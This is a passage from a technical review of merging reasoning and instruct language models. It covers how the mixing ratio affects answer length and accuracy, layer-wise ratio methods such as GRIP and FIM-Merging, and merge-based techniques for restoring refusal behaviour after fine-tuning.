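Below λ = 0.4, responses to ordinary questions get longer but almost never contain the closing marker. At λ = 0.2, the merge still opened a chemistry answer in the Instruct model's style, working through the data step by step, and then chose the wrong compound. On AIME, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 76.7% to 90% by λ = 0.4. The average score rose by only 9 points, so the model could solve more problems, but not reliably.

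Between 0.4 and 0.6, the closing marker goes from almost absent to almost universal. The average AIME score rises from 55.8% to 71%, while the share of problems solved at least once stays at 90%, so all of the improvement is in reliability. The AIME answers don't get much longer, which makes 0.6 attractive for saving tokens.

Above λ = 0.6, every response has a separate thinking section, which gets longer as λ increases. On AIME, raising λ from 0.6 to 0.8 adds about 4,900 tokens and improves accuracy by 9.5 points. Raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds another 5,200 tokens with no measurable gain in accuracy.

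The closing marker is a poor measure of whether a model is reasoning, though. In one example from the paper, a prompt asks the model whether it considers itself smart and requires it to reply with one of three phrases. The merge at λ = 0.4 reasoned at length, much as the Thinking model did, then wrote a marker that opens a tool call instead of the closing marker and gave an acceptable reply. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues' measure counts this as a response without thinking. On GPQA, the answers at λ = 0.4 were ten times as long as the Instruct model's and scored 20 points higher, but only 4% contained the closing marker.

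So much of the reasoning appears before the second stage, when the model learns, among other things, to mark where its thinking ends. The missing marker probably also explains the odd dip in IFEval scores. If IFEval's checking program can't detect where the thinking ends, it will treat all of it as the answer. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues attribute the dip in the first stage to prompts with length limits, which fits this explanation. Scores recovered at λ = 0.6, where 99.6% of IFEval responses had the marker.

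The two Qwen3 studies track different measures, which may explain why they seem to disagree about where the big change happens in the 4B model. Lan and colleagues, who put it between 0.6 and 0.7, looked at accuracy and length on competitions, while the three stages closely follow the closing marker. In the table, the AIME score rises by 9.5 points between 0.6 and 0.8, slightly more than the 8.5 points it gains between 0.5 and 0.6. Because the table has no entry for 0.7, there could easily be a steep rise just above 0.6.

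For the 30B pair, the second stage ran from 0.5 to 0.8. The closing marker again appeared at a higher λ on the harder test. At λ = 0.6, it appeared in 90.1% of GPQA responses but only 48.1% of AIME responses. This supports Lan and colleagues' finding about difficulty with a measure that doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues also found three stages when they merged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, with the second stage between 0.4 and 0.8. The three-stage pattern therefore carries over to another model family, but the stage boundaries have to be measured again.

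The Pareto improvements in these results are solid savings in tokens, but there is no good evidence that the merges reason better than the Thinking model. At λ = 0.8, the 4B merge matched the Thinking model on AIME with 23% fewer tokens, and it used 26% fewer on IFEval and 8% fewer on GPQA. The 30B merge at λ = 0.9 scored 86% on AIME against the Thinking model's 85%, with 8% fewer tokens. With 1,920 answers per model, each of those two scores has a standard error of up to 0.8 points from chance alone, so a one-point lead means little.

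Taiqiang Wu and colleagues also claim that interpolation beats more elaborate merging methods. The comparison was unfair to those methods, because the researchers tried many values of λ for interpolation but took the other methods' settings from earlier work. Their SLERP merge scored 62.6% on AIME with 10,944 tokens, almost the same as interpolation at λ = 0.5. SLERP probably offers a similar trade-off between accuracy and length, with this merge at a different point along it.

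### Why the change is not gradual

Moving the weights evenly from one parent to the other changes the model's behavior unevenly, and would do so even if the model's internal scores changed in proportion to λ.

A language model turns its scores into probabilities, and this conversion has the shape of an S. Suppose the model is at a point where it must choose between writing the closing marker and writing something else. Let the difference between the two scores be −10 in the Instruct model and +10 in the Thinking model, and let it change evenly with λ. The probability of writing the marker is then

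P = 1 / (1 + e^−(20λ − 10))

This is 2% at λ = 0.3, 12% at 0.4, 50% at 0.5, 88% at 0.6 and 98% at 0.7. The numbers −10 and +10 are invented, but the result looks a lot like the column for the closing marker in the table.

The same curve applies to words that steer the chain of thought. After writing "wait", the model is likely to check its work, but it usually stops after writing a final answer. A small shift in the probability of a few such words can add or remove thousands of tokens.

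Long problems sharpen the curve further and move it to the right. If a problem takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it solves the whole problem with probability pⁿ, assuming that it never catches a mistake. The table shows what happens as p improves:

| Accuracy per step | 10-step problem | 100-step problem |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
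| 99% | 90% | 37% |

The model solves the 10-step problem most of the time before its success rate on the 100-step problem begins to rise. This would be enough to make scores rise later on HMMT than on AIME, without any sudden change inside the model. Lan and colleagues call the steep region a "phase change" and compare it with the sudden appearance of abilities as models get more training. The curves are consistent with that, but steady improvement would produce the same curves on a test that gives no credit for partial solutions.

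Interactions between layers, like those in the previous section's toy network, also add non-linearity inside the model. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues applied the λ = 0.8 merge to one third of the 4B model's layers at a time and left the rest as they were in the Instruct model. On AIME, merging the first third lowered the score by 4.1 points, merging the middle third raised it by 8.1 and merging the last third raised it by 4.8. Merging all the layers raised the score by 34 points, while the three separate effects add up to only about 9.

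The parts of each layer depend on one another too. A transformer layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. When Taiqiang Wu and colleagues merged only the attention modules, the closing marker appeared in 0.7% of AIME answers. When they merged only the feed-forward modules, the marker appeared in 99.9% of answers, but the score was 9 points lower than with the full merge.

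In *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs*, Xia (2026) also argues that the outputs of such merges don't change linearly with the mixing ratio, and therefore gives each layer its own ratio.

### Is a merged model a rolled-back checkpoint?

Lan and colleagues' hypothesis that a merge resembles an intermediate training checkpoint would explain several of their results. Reasoning would appear suddenly along the interpolation line because it appears suddenly in training. Merges would rarely collapse because checkpoints from a stable training run are working models. The hypothesis would also explain the Pareto improvements if the Thinking model reached its best accuracy partway through training and then only learned to write more, since an earlier checkpoint would be just as accurate with shorter answers.

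Other work offers some independent support for parts of this. Kimi Team found that accuracy and length rose together during reinforcement learning, so earlier checkpoints tend to give shorter answers. In work described in the previous section, the weights moved along a nearly straight line during RLVR. Where that holds, points on the line between the starting model and the finished one should lie close to real checkpoints.

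But the hypothesis fits poorly with the pair of models that inspired it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Qwen's training method differed from the path they hypothesize. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues compared weights across five pairs of models and found the 4B Instruct and Thinking models closer to each other than either was to the original Qwen3-4B or its base. This doesn't settle whether the two are siblings, trained separately from a common parent. If they are, training never followed the line between them.

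The merges in the middle of the line also behave in ways that seem unlikely in a training run. It would be strange for a developer's model to start at 83.5% on IFEval, fall to 68.8% and finish at 86.6%, while its answers became five times as long and then shrank again. A wrong marker at the end of the thinking section looks more like a blend of two formats than an early stage of learning one. The hypothesis is more believable near λ = 1, where the merges keep the Thinking model's format and differ from that model mainly in answer length.

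A proper test needs a model whose developer saved checkpoints during reasoning training. Researchers could merge the starting checkpoint with the final one at several values of λ, then match each merge with the saved checkpoint whose answers have the same average length. If the hypothesis is right, the merge and checkpoint in each pair should have similar accuracy, solve mostly the same problems and make the same formatting mistakes. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models and their base would suit this test.

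The same experiment should include a merge of sibling models. If siblings merge equally well with no training path between them, rolling back training can't be the whole explanation. It would also help to check whether accuracy levels off before length does in the saved checkpoints, because the explanation of the Pareto improvements depends on it.

If merging rolls training back, developers could get the same choice of models by saving more checkpoints, and a merge could never combine the best of two separate training runs. Merging the 4B Thinking model with the original Qwen3-4B at λ = 0.8 gave 81.9% on AIME with 19,963 tokens. Replacing Qwen3-4B with the raw base model gave 67.7% with 18,867 tokens. The other parent clearly contributes something of its own, so the result depends on more than how much of the Thinking model remains.

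### Choosing λ for a token budget

Suppose a developer wants to run the 4B model on problems like those in AIME 2025, with a limit of 15,000 tokens per answer on average. The Thinking model uses 22,813, and even the Instruct model goes slightly over, at 15,097. In the table, the λ = 0.6 merge stays within the limit at 12,681 tokens and scores 71%, while the λ = 0.8 merge exceeds it at 17,574.

Drawing a straight line between those two points gives

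λ ≈ 0.6 + 0.2 × (15,000 − 12,681) / (17,574 − 12,681) ≈ 0.695

The same line predicts a score of about 75.5%. Lan and colleagues found the steepest changes in this region, so the prediction is useful only for choosing which values of λ to test. Sensible candidates would be 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. If none of them stays under 15,000 tokens, the developer can fall back on λ = 0.6.

For the 30B pair, the same calculation gives λ ≈ 0.72 and a score of about 80.5%, so the ratio can't be copied from one model to another.

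The choice of λ can't be copied from one kind of question to another either. If 60% of a service's requests resembled IFEval, 30% resembled GPQA and 10% resembled AIME, the figures for the 4B pair imply that the Thinking model would average about 6,270 tokens per request. A merge at λ = 0.8 would average 5,220, and one at λ = 0.6 would average 4,770. But at λ = 0.4 the average would rise to 6,830, more than the Thinking model's, because that merge writes so much in reply to simple instructions. With a budget of 5,000 tokens per request on average, λ = 0.6 would be the best choice in the table.

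Testing a ratio properly takes a fair amount of computing. Repeating Taiqiang Wu and colleagues' AIME measurement at 15,000 tokens per answer requires generating 30 × 64 × 15,000 tokens (about 29 million) for each value of λ. Using fewer samples would take less computing but could easily miss a difference of a few points. Han Wu and colleagues found that changing their merging coefficient by 0.1 typically moved the overall score by 0.5 to 1 point, while in the Qwen3 table the step from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the AIME score by 8.5 points. This sensitivity is part of the motivation for *Multi-objective Evolutionary Merging Enables Efficient Reasoning Models*, which replaces the fixed setting with an automated search for good trade-offs between accuracy and length.

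A merge that averages 15,000 tokens per answer will exceed that on many problems, probably the hardest ones, so a hard limit of 15,000 would cut those answers off. A developer with a hard limit should run the tests with it in place and choose the λ that scores best, which may well be lower than the one that fits an average budget of the same size.

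## Setting the mixing ratio layer by layer

A single mixing ratio gives every layer the same blend of the two parent models, but layers don't contribute equally to reasoning or to the length of answers. In Taiqiang Wu and colleagues' experiments, merging only the middle third of the layers raised the AIME score, and merging only the first third lowered it. A developer who lowers λ in every layer to save tokens may therefore lose accuracy by changing layers that had little effect on length.

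Suppose reducing λ from 0.8 to 0.5 in layer A saves 1,000 tokens and lowers accuracy by one point, while the same change in layer B saves 100 tokens and lowers accuracy by three points. With a single ratio, the developer has to reduce λ in both layers, which saves 1,100 tokens but loses four points. With separate ratios, the developer can reduce λ in layer A alone, which saves 1,000 tokens and loses one point.

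These numbers are invented. The hard part is finding out which layers are like A. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so even two possible ratios per layer would give about 69 billion combinations to test. Most researchers avoid the search by computing a score for each layer and using a formula to turn it into a ratio.

### Ratios from activations

Activations are the numbers that a layer passes on as the model reads a text. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models*, run about 100 problems through both parents and estimate how much one parent's activations reveal about the other's (their mutual information). Their method, ACM, gives a layer less of the reasoning model where this value is high, because there the parents already do much the same thing:

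λ = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7 I))

Here, I is the layer's mutual information minus the largest value found. The raw value was about 4 in the embedding and output layers and about 2.5 in the middle layers. If 4 is the largest value, the ratios are 0.50 and 0.74, respectively. The rule is slightly odd because the choice of ratio matters least where the parents agree.

At 7B, adding these ratios to a TIES merge of Qwen2.5-Math and its R1-distilled relative raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 54.8% to 55.8% and increased the reduction in answer length from 53.0% to 55.3%. At 1.5B, accuracy rose by 4.2 points, but answers became slightly longer. Like Han Wu and colleagues, Yao and colleagues struggled to shorten mathematics answers with 14B and 32B models.

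*Outlier Matters* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines outliers as activations more than five times the average. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, outliers are rare and cluster in the first and last layers. Accuracy fell much faster when the team lowered λ in the layers with many outliers than when they lowered it in the layers with few.

The method, ORCA, therefore gives layers with many outliers up to 0.1 more of the reasoning model than the target ratio and layers with few up to 0.1 less. It also scales down the reasoning model's weights in layers where its largest weight exceeds the base model's. Finally, while the model is answering, ORCA sends a quarter of the input's tokens ahead through the next few layers at three points in the network, counts the outliers and adjusts those layers' ratios to match. This adds only 2.7% to the running time, but it requires keeping both parents' weights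 for those layers, so the result is not quite a single merged model.

Qiyuan Zhu and colleagues also tested other ways of spreading the ratios over the 7B model's layers:

| Ratios across the layers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 53.6% |
| Random | 52.7% |
| Rising with depth | 45.6% |
| Falling with depth | 47.2% |
| Guided by outliers | 54.9% |

A bad pattern of ratios lowers the average far more than a good one raises it. The outlier-guided ratios beat uniform ones by 1.3 points, about what solving two more AIME problems would add to this average.

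The best complete version builds on AIM, the method also used in the earlier AIM-TIES merge. Nobari, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues introduced AIM in *Activation-Informed Merging of Large Language Models* (2025). The best complete version scored 57.4% with answers of 1,696 tokens, while the reasoning parent scored 58.3% with answers of 3,817 tokens. On AIME 2024, the merged model scored 33.3%, compared with 43.3% for the parent.

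### Ratios from curvature

Xia's method, FIM-Merging, needs no sample problems. It feeds the base model eight sequences of 64 random tokens and measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in each weight. The average squared response is that weight's Fisher information. A layer's score is its Fisher information multiplied by the squared size of its task vector.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first layer's Fisher information was about 1,700 times that of layer 25. Xia's formula maps such differences to a narrow range of mixing ratios, from λ = 0.5 for the layer with the highest score to about 0.73 for the layer with the lowest. Early layers tend to have high scores, so the reasoning model gets the least weight in those layers.

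Xia justifies this with a bound on merging error, derived from the second-order formula in the discussion of why merging works. The bound grows with λ(1 − λ) and uses Fisher information in place of the curvature. This substitution is loose, because a weight could have a high Fisher score yet cause no merging error if the output changed in exact proportion to changes in that weight.

The larger problem is that the rule puts the most sensitive layers where the bound is loosest. Xia wants to treat these layers conservatively, so gives them a smaller share of the reasoning model. But λ(1 − λ) is about 0.20 at λ = 0.73 and rises to 0.25 at λ = 0.5.

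Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, compute nearly the same score but use it in the opposite way, giving the most sensitive layers more of the reasoning model. They estimate each layer's total curvature with 16 random vectors of +1s and −1s and multiply it by the squared size of the task vector. "Low-rank" in the title refers only to this estimate. The bound doesn't show which approach is right, because λ(1 − λ) is the same at 0.3 and 0.7 and the error shrinks as the merged model approaches either parent.

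At 1.5B parameters, the paper's best merge averaged 48.8% accuracy with 2,126 tokens, while the reasoning parent averaged 47.3% with 5,276 tokens, so the merge used 59.7% fewer tokens. The 93.1% reduction reported in the abstract comes from a setting where accuracy drops to nearly the base model's level.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the paper's results. The 7B averages are said to cover six tests, but they equal the mean of the three tests in the table. The formula is also meant to keep the average ratio near a chosen target but lowers it by up to 0.15, so some of the shortening may come from using less of the reasoning model overall.

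The four scoring methods disagree about where the reasoning model matters most:

| Method | Layers that get the most of the reasoning model |
|---|---|
| ACM | Middle layers, more than the embedding and output layers |
| ORCA | First and last layers |
| FIM-Merging | Late layers |
| Low-rank hierarchical merging | First and last layers |

Each team reports that its method beats a single ratio for all layers. Yet FIM-Merging's pattern resembles the "rising with depth" arrangement that did worst in Qiyuan Zhu and colleagues' test, though the ratios in that test may have varied over a different range. If opposite rules both help, the gains probably don't come from the scores. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between layers may matter little, and the gains may come from other parts of each recipe, such as how many small changes it trims.

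### Ratios from sorted questions

A merged model should ideally answer easy questions briefly and still reason at length about hard ones. Zhong, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *QA-Merging*, build this preference into the calibration data:

1. Take 128 questions and sample 12 answers to each from both parents.
2. Label each question with the parent that was right more often, or with the briefer parent if they tied.
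3. Find the 30% of layers where the parents' internal states differ most, which tend to be in the middle and later part of the network.
4. In those layers, train a separate ratio for every weight, so that the merged layer's output resembles that of the preferred parent on each question.
5. Average the parents in the remaining layers and add a correction matrix to each.

QA stands for "query-adaptive", but questions affect the ratios only during calibration. Calibration produces one fixed model, which uses the same ratios for every question.

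With the Qwen3-4B pair, this model averaged 76.4% on seven tests with 5,959 tokens. A plain average of the parents scored 73.5% with 6,222 tokens, and the Thinking model scored 79.3% with 11,566. The calibration questions came from three of the test sets, which could have inflated the result, but the merge also beat the plain average by about four points on the other four tests. It does much worse than the Thinking model on hard problems, scoring 67.8% on AIME 2025 compared with 80.3%.

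The 1.5B results are less convincing. Zhong and colleagues report an average of 44.9% for their merge and 44.3% for the reasoning parent across seven tests. But the parent's score and token count on one of those tests, OlympiadBench, are identical to those in Yao and colleagues' paper, where a limit of about 10,000 tokens lowered the parent's score. Without OlympiadBench, the parent averages 46.6% and the merge 45.5%.

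The baselines at this size are also inconsistent across papers. A plain average of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its distilled relative scores 12.2% on MATH500 according to Yao and colleagues, 68.2% according to Yu and colleagues and 76.2% according to Zhong and colleagues. Averaging two models equally leaves nothing to tune, so the gap must come from how each team handled or tested the models. An improvement over the 12.2% baseline is therefore very weak evidence that layer-by-layer ratios help.

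The best independent test of ACM is the 4B pair, which Yao and colleagues hadn't used. On that pair, ACM scored 71.3% with 6,061 tokens. Its score was 2.2 points below the plain average's, and its outputs were only slightly shorter.

### Does a 92.6% cut leave a reasoning model?

FIM-Merging also had its most striking result at 1.5B. Combined with a TIES merge, it averaged 47.3% on six mathematics tests, above the reasoning parent's 41.0%, while answer length fell from 5,671 tokens to 411, which Xia reports as a 92.6% reduction.

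But the other parent, which never learned to write long chains of thought, averages 643 tokens. The merged model writes about a third less than that, so it is hard to see it as a reasoning model with the unnecessary text removed. The settings also suggest this, because at this size Xia keeps only the largest 20% of the changes in the task vector and then scales them down, which leaves most weights at the base model's values.

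A more likely explanation is that the merge improved the short-answer parent. Adding some of what the distilled model learned may be enough to make the base model set out a solution properly and finish with an answer, without making it explore alternatives or check its work. The base model has room for this kind of improvement. Yao and colleagues measured it at 36.2% on MATH500 and Yu and colleagues at 62.8%, so its score depends heavily on how the test is set up.

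The comparison with the reasoning parent also favors the merge more than it appears to. Xia took the parent's scores from Yao and colleagues' runs, which capped output length, and where the parent got 69.6% on MATH500 and 20% on AIME 2024. The merge equalled that AIME score. When Zhong and colleagues allowed the parent longer outputs, it reached 80.6% on MATH500 and 29.2% on AIME 2024.

Counting the signs that a model checks its work, as Han Wu and colleagues did for their merges, would help settle the matter. A model that scores 47.3% using 411 tokens may be very useful, but a developer who wants one could also start from an instruct model tuned for mathematics.

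At 7B, FIM-Merging scored 90.2% on MATH500, above the reasoning parent's 87.4%. Xia reports no answer lengths at this size, so it is unclear whether merging also shortened the answers. Xia also claims that FIM-Merging beat ACM on AIME 2024 by 36.7% to 33.3%, or 11 problems to 10. However, FIM-Merging's score came from a majority vote over 16 answers per problem, while ACM's came from a single answer.

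### GRIP: training the ratios with a reward

*GRIP* (Wu and Lin, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of scoring formulas to set the ratios. It freezes Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and trains 74 numbers: one for the attention module and one for the feed-forward module in each of the 36 layers, one for the final normalization layer, and one shared by the input embedding and output layer.

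Training could push a ratio below 0 or above 1, so each trained number ρ goes through an S-shaped function (a sigmoid) first:

λₖ = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρₖ))

GRIP then interpolates the weights of module k, written θₖ, with that module's own ratio. Every ratio starts at 0.8. At each step, the merged model answers a batch of mathematics problems, and ordinary reinforcement learning works out how each weight should change to earn more reward. GRIP doesn't make those changes. It keeps only the part that lies along the line between the parents:

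∂L/∂ρₖ = ⟨∂L/∂θₖ, θₖ,thinking − θₖ,instruct⟩ × λₖ(1 − λₖ)

L is the loss, which falls as the expected reward rises, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. For example, in a module with two weights, the Thinking model's first weight might be 0.08 higher than the Instruct model's and its second 0.02 lower, with loss gradients of −3 and +1. The products are −0.24 and −0.02, which add up to −0.26. At λ = 0.8 the last factor is 0.16, so the gradient is about −0.04. Because the gradient is negative, the update raises the module's share of the Thinking model. GRIP can't make a change that lies off the line between the parents, even if that change would be best for the module.

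The reward is 0 for a wrong answer. For a correct one it is

r = 1 − 0.4 × g

where g runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how the answer's length compares with the other correct answers to the same problem. A correct answer of average length earns 0.80. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. No correct answer earns less than 0.6, so a short wrong answer never beats a long correct one.

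Two other features of the training also push the model towards short answers. The model answers each problem 16 times, and the algorithm rescales the 16 rewards to a standard spread. If all 16 answers are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and the rescaling enlarges those small differences to the standard spread, so easy problems can push the model towards short answers as strongly as hard problems push it towards correct ones. Training also cuts answers off at 10,240 tokens, and an answer without a result earns no reward. The Thinking model averages nearly twice that length on AIME 2025.

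Training ran for 750 steps, about 42 hours on eight GPUs. The average ratios then settled at roughly these values:

| Layers | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| First 9 | 0.85–0.90 | 0.75 |
| Middle 18 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Last 9 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The early layers stayed closest to the Thinking model, the opposite of FIM-Merging's rule. The feed-forward column has a faint U shape, which fits ORCA better. But individual layers vary a lot around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, and a run with a different random seed might find other ratios that work just as well.

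### Attention and feed-forward modules

Before training any mixing ratios, So and colleagues checked whether attention and feed-forward modules need different ones. They varied λ for one kind of module from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and held everything else at 0.5. Varying λ for the attention modules kept average accuracy on five tests between 69.0% and 72.2% and lengthened answers by 26%. Varying it for the feed-forward modules raised accuracy from 61.2% to a peak of 78.2% and lengthened answers by 178%.

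The feed-forward modules clearly account for most of the difference between these two parents, but the claim by So and colleagues that attention is "largely inert" is too strong. In Taiqiang Wu and colleagues' tests on the same pair, merging only the feed-forward modules scored 9 points lower on AIME than merging everything. Attention may matter more once the feed-forward modules are close to the Thinking model, and a sweep that holds them at 0.5 would not show this.

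Merging with attention at 0.5 and feed-forward modules at 0.9 gives the peak score of 78.2%, higher than the 76.5% GRIP reaches on the same tests with 74 trained ratios. Because So and colleagues found this peak by looking at test scores, it is partly luck, and the merged model may well write longer answers than GRIP's. Still, a developer could try two hand-set ratios in an afternoon before deciding whether to train 74 of them.

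### How much GRIP gains

These are the main results for the 4B pair. The averages cover AIME 2025, MATH500, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The linear and SLERP merges use λ = 0.8.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 76.0% | 10,856 | 73.3% | 89.4% | 56.0% |
| Instruct | 58.3% | 3,153 | 36.7% | 85.6% | 30.3% |
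| Linear | 75.7% | 9,189 | 73.3% | 88.0% | 53.1% |
| SLERP | 76.5% | 9,272 | 76.7% | 89.0% | 53.7% |
| Evolutionary search | 70.1% | 8,413 | 60.0% | 85.8% | 42.9% |
| GRIP | 76.5% | 7,930 | 80.0% | 86.7% | 51.4% |

GRIP uses 27% fewer tokens than the Thinking model, which is a large enough saving to take seriously. Its 6.7-point accuracy gain on AIME 2025 is too small to take seriously, because it amounts to two problems out of 30 (24 correct instead of 22). Other teams report about 80% for the unmodified Thinking model on this test, the same as GRIP's score. The limit of 32,768 tokens that So and colleagues set for every answer probably hurt the Thinking model most, because it writes the most.

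Without AIME, the Thinking model averages 76.7%, SLERP 76.5% and GRIP 75.7%. GRIP scored 2.7 points below the Thinking model on MATH500 and 4.6 below it on LiveCodeBench, where it solved 90 of 175 problems instead of 98. A difference of eight problems could be chance, but every merge in the table scored below the Thinking model on code. GRIP trained only on mathematics, so its reward included no penalty for getting worse at programming.

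SLERP matches GRIP's average accuracy with no training. GRIP's answers are 14.5% shorter than SLERP's, but about two thirds of that difference comes from the 30 AIME problems. On the other four tests, GRIP's answers are about 7% shorter.

The comparison with evolutionary search is better evidence for the method. The search tuned the same 74 ratios on the same problems with the same goal, but it got only one score for each complete set of ratios, which didn't show which ratios had helped. The resulting model was less accurate and gave longer answers than GRIP's. The search tried only six candidates at a time, which is few for 74 ratios, so a bigger search might narrow the gap.

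So and colleagues also trained one ratio per layer, shared by attention and feed-forward modules, and got 73.5% with 7,571 tokens. They tested that version after 230 steps and GRIP after 750, so the three-point difference may partly reflect the shorter training.

No single-ratio merge in the table gives answers as short as GRIP's, though a developer could get one by lowering λ. GRIP shortened AIME answers by 39.7%. Judging by Taiqiang Wu and colleagues' figures, a single ratio would need a λ of about 0.64 to do the same, and the AIME score would drop by around 7 points. GRIP's score didn't drop, which favors separate ratios. But the advantage amounts to about four AIME problems, measured on a single 4B pair. Sampling 64 answers per problem from both merges at the same answer length would be a much firmer test.

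## Restoring refusals and other safety behaviour

A merge that shortens answers combines two models that can both solve the problem. Restoring safety is harder, because the merged model needs refusals from one parent and long reasoning from the other. Developers have tried three ways of bringing the refusals in:

| Procedure | Inputs | Calculation | Assumption about the safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
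| Ancestor merge | The reasoning model and the aligned checkpoint it came from | Weighted average | The checkpoint refused harmful requests before the later training |
| Sibling merge | The reasoning model and another model from the same base that had safety training | Weighted average, sometimes of selected weights only | The sibling's refusals survive dilution |
| Safety task vector | The reasoning model, plus a safer and a less safe version of a related model | Safer version minus less safe version, scaled and added to the reasoning model | The two versions differ in safety and little else |

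Suppose reasoning training moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.28, while safety training on the same starting model moved it to 0.17. At λ = 0.75, the ancestor merge gives 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.28 = 0.26, and the sibling merge gives 0.25 × 0.17 + 0.75 × 0.28 = 0.2525. The safety task vector is 0.17 − 0.20 = −0.03, and adding half of it to the reasoning model's weight gives 0.28 − 0.015 = 0.265.

In a comparison in *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), the task vector was the worst at preserving what the model had learned, even though it leaves all of the reasoning training in place and both averages undo a quarter of it.

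### Merging back with the aligned ancestor

The ancestor merge needs no safety data or further training. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned instruct models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families on harmless data for step-by-step reasoning, medical advice, coding and software tool use. In every case, the fine-tuned model answered more harmful requests than the original. Averaging the two often reduced harmful answers to near the original's rate while keeping or improving the task score. It also restored most of the instruction-following that Llama 3 had lost.

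Farn and colleagues chose λ by task performance alone, so they got this safety without tuning for it. The method helped at every model size they tried, from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

Reasoning models are a harder case. Farn and colleagues used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the matrices, whereas reasoning training usually changes far more. The ancestor also has to be a model that refuses. Merging R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B can shorten answers, but the mathematics model has few refusals to restore. Merging towards a raw base model can even lower safety scores, as Hu and colleagues found on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text.

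Djuhera and colleagues were less impressed by the ancestor merge. They fine-tuned four instruct models with LoRA, once on GSM8K and once on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. A safety classifier then counted harmful answers to two sets of dangerous requests, DirectHarm and HexPhi. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on GSM8K:

| Model | GSM8K | Harmful answers, DirectHarm | Harmful answers, HexPhi |
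|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 54.6% | 14.2% | 13.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 77.0% | 22.1% | 17.3% |
| Merged with the original | 65.7% | 17.7% | 15.4% |
| RESTA (safety task vector) | 56.3% | 18.3% | 16.2% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.4% | 10.1% | 10.3% |

The paper concludes that merging with the plain instruct model erases what the model learned from fine-tuning. In this case it erased about half, since all three of the merged model's scores are close to the midpoint between those of the original and fine-tuned models.

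In six of the eight combinations of model and task, though, the ancestor merge lost less than 1.5 points of task accuracy. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, it lost 0.8 points and gave slightly fewer harmful answers to DirectHarm than the original model. Djuhera and colleagues used one weighting for every model, whereas Farn and colleagues picked λ separately for each. A higher λ might have avoided much of the loss in the other two combinations.

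Ancestors also differ in how much safety a merge can restore. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the DirectHarm requests, and the older Llama-2-7B-Chat to 5%. A developer who wants a lower rate than the ancestor's needs another source of safe behaviour.

### Subtracting a harmful model

RESTA, which Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets its safety task vector by fine-tuning a copy of the aligned model on harmful questions with harmful answers. The developer records how the weights changed and subtracts a fraction of that change from the model that needs repair.

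In the tests by Djuhera and colleagues, subtracting half of the change removed nearly all of Qwen2.5's improvement on GSM8K but only about half of the added harm. Safety recovered better for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose harmful answers to DirectHarm fell from 28.3% to 11.9%, but its GSM8K score fell from 78.2% to 74.2%, almost back to the 73.8% it had before fine-tuning.

A likely reason is that training the harmful copy on thousands of direct answers also taught it to answer in a certain format and to be willing to answer at all, and the subtraction removes some of that too. Song and Zheng describe the same dilemma for this family of methods: subtracting a lot damages fluency and task performance, but subtracting a little may leave the model unsafe. They also point out that anyone can reverse the arithmetic to remove a model's safety.

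The comparison may be unfair to RESTA, because its original training data were unavailable and Djuhera and colleagues built the harmful copies from two public datasets instead.

### Replacing only some of the layers

SafeMERGE is a sibling merge that mixes in the safe model only where fine-tuning seems to have damaged safety. It works like this:

1. Fine-tune the instruct model on the task with LoRA. For a given matrix, call the change ΔW.
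2. Fine-tune a second copy on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Djuhera and colleagues tried 100 to 2,500 examples and kept the safest result.
3. Subtract the raw base model from the instruct model to get V, the change that alignment training made to the same matrix.
4. Calculate C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖ and the cosine similarity ρ between ΔW and CΔW. Multiplying by C strengthens the parts of ΔW that lie along the directions that alignment training changed most.
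5. If ρ is below a threshold, usually around 0.7, average ΔW with the safe copy's change. Otherwise keep ΔW.

At the best mixing ratios, the fine-tuned model had 60% to 90% of the weight. In the Qwen models, SafeMERGE blended 34 of 56 candidate matrices.

Across the eight combinations, SafeMERGE's task accuracy was never more than about 0.4 points below the fine-tuned model's. In the six that didn't involve Llama 2, it also gave fewer harmful answers to DirectHarm than the original instruct model, which a plain ancestor merge can't be expected to do. The closest competitor was a training method that mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

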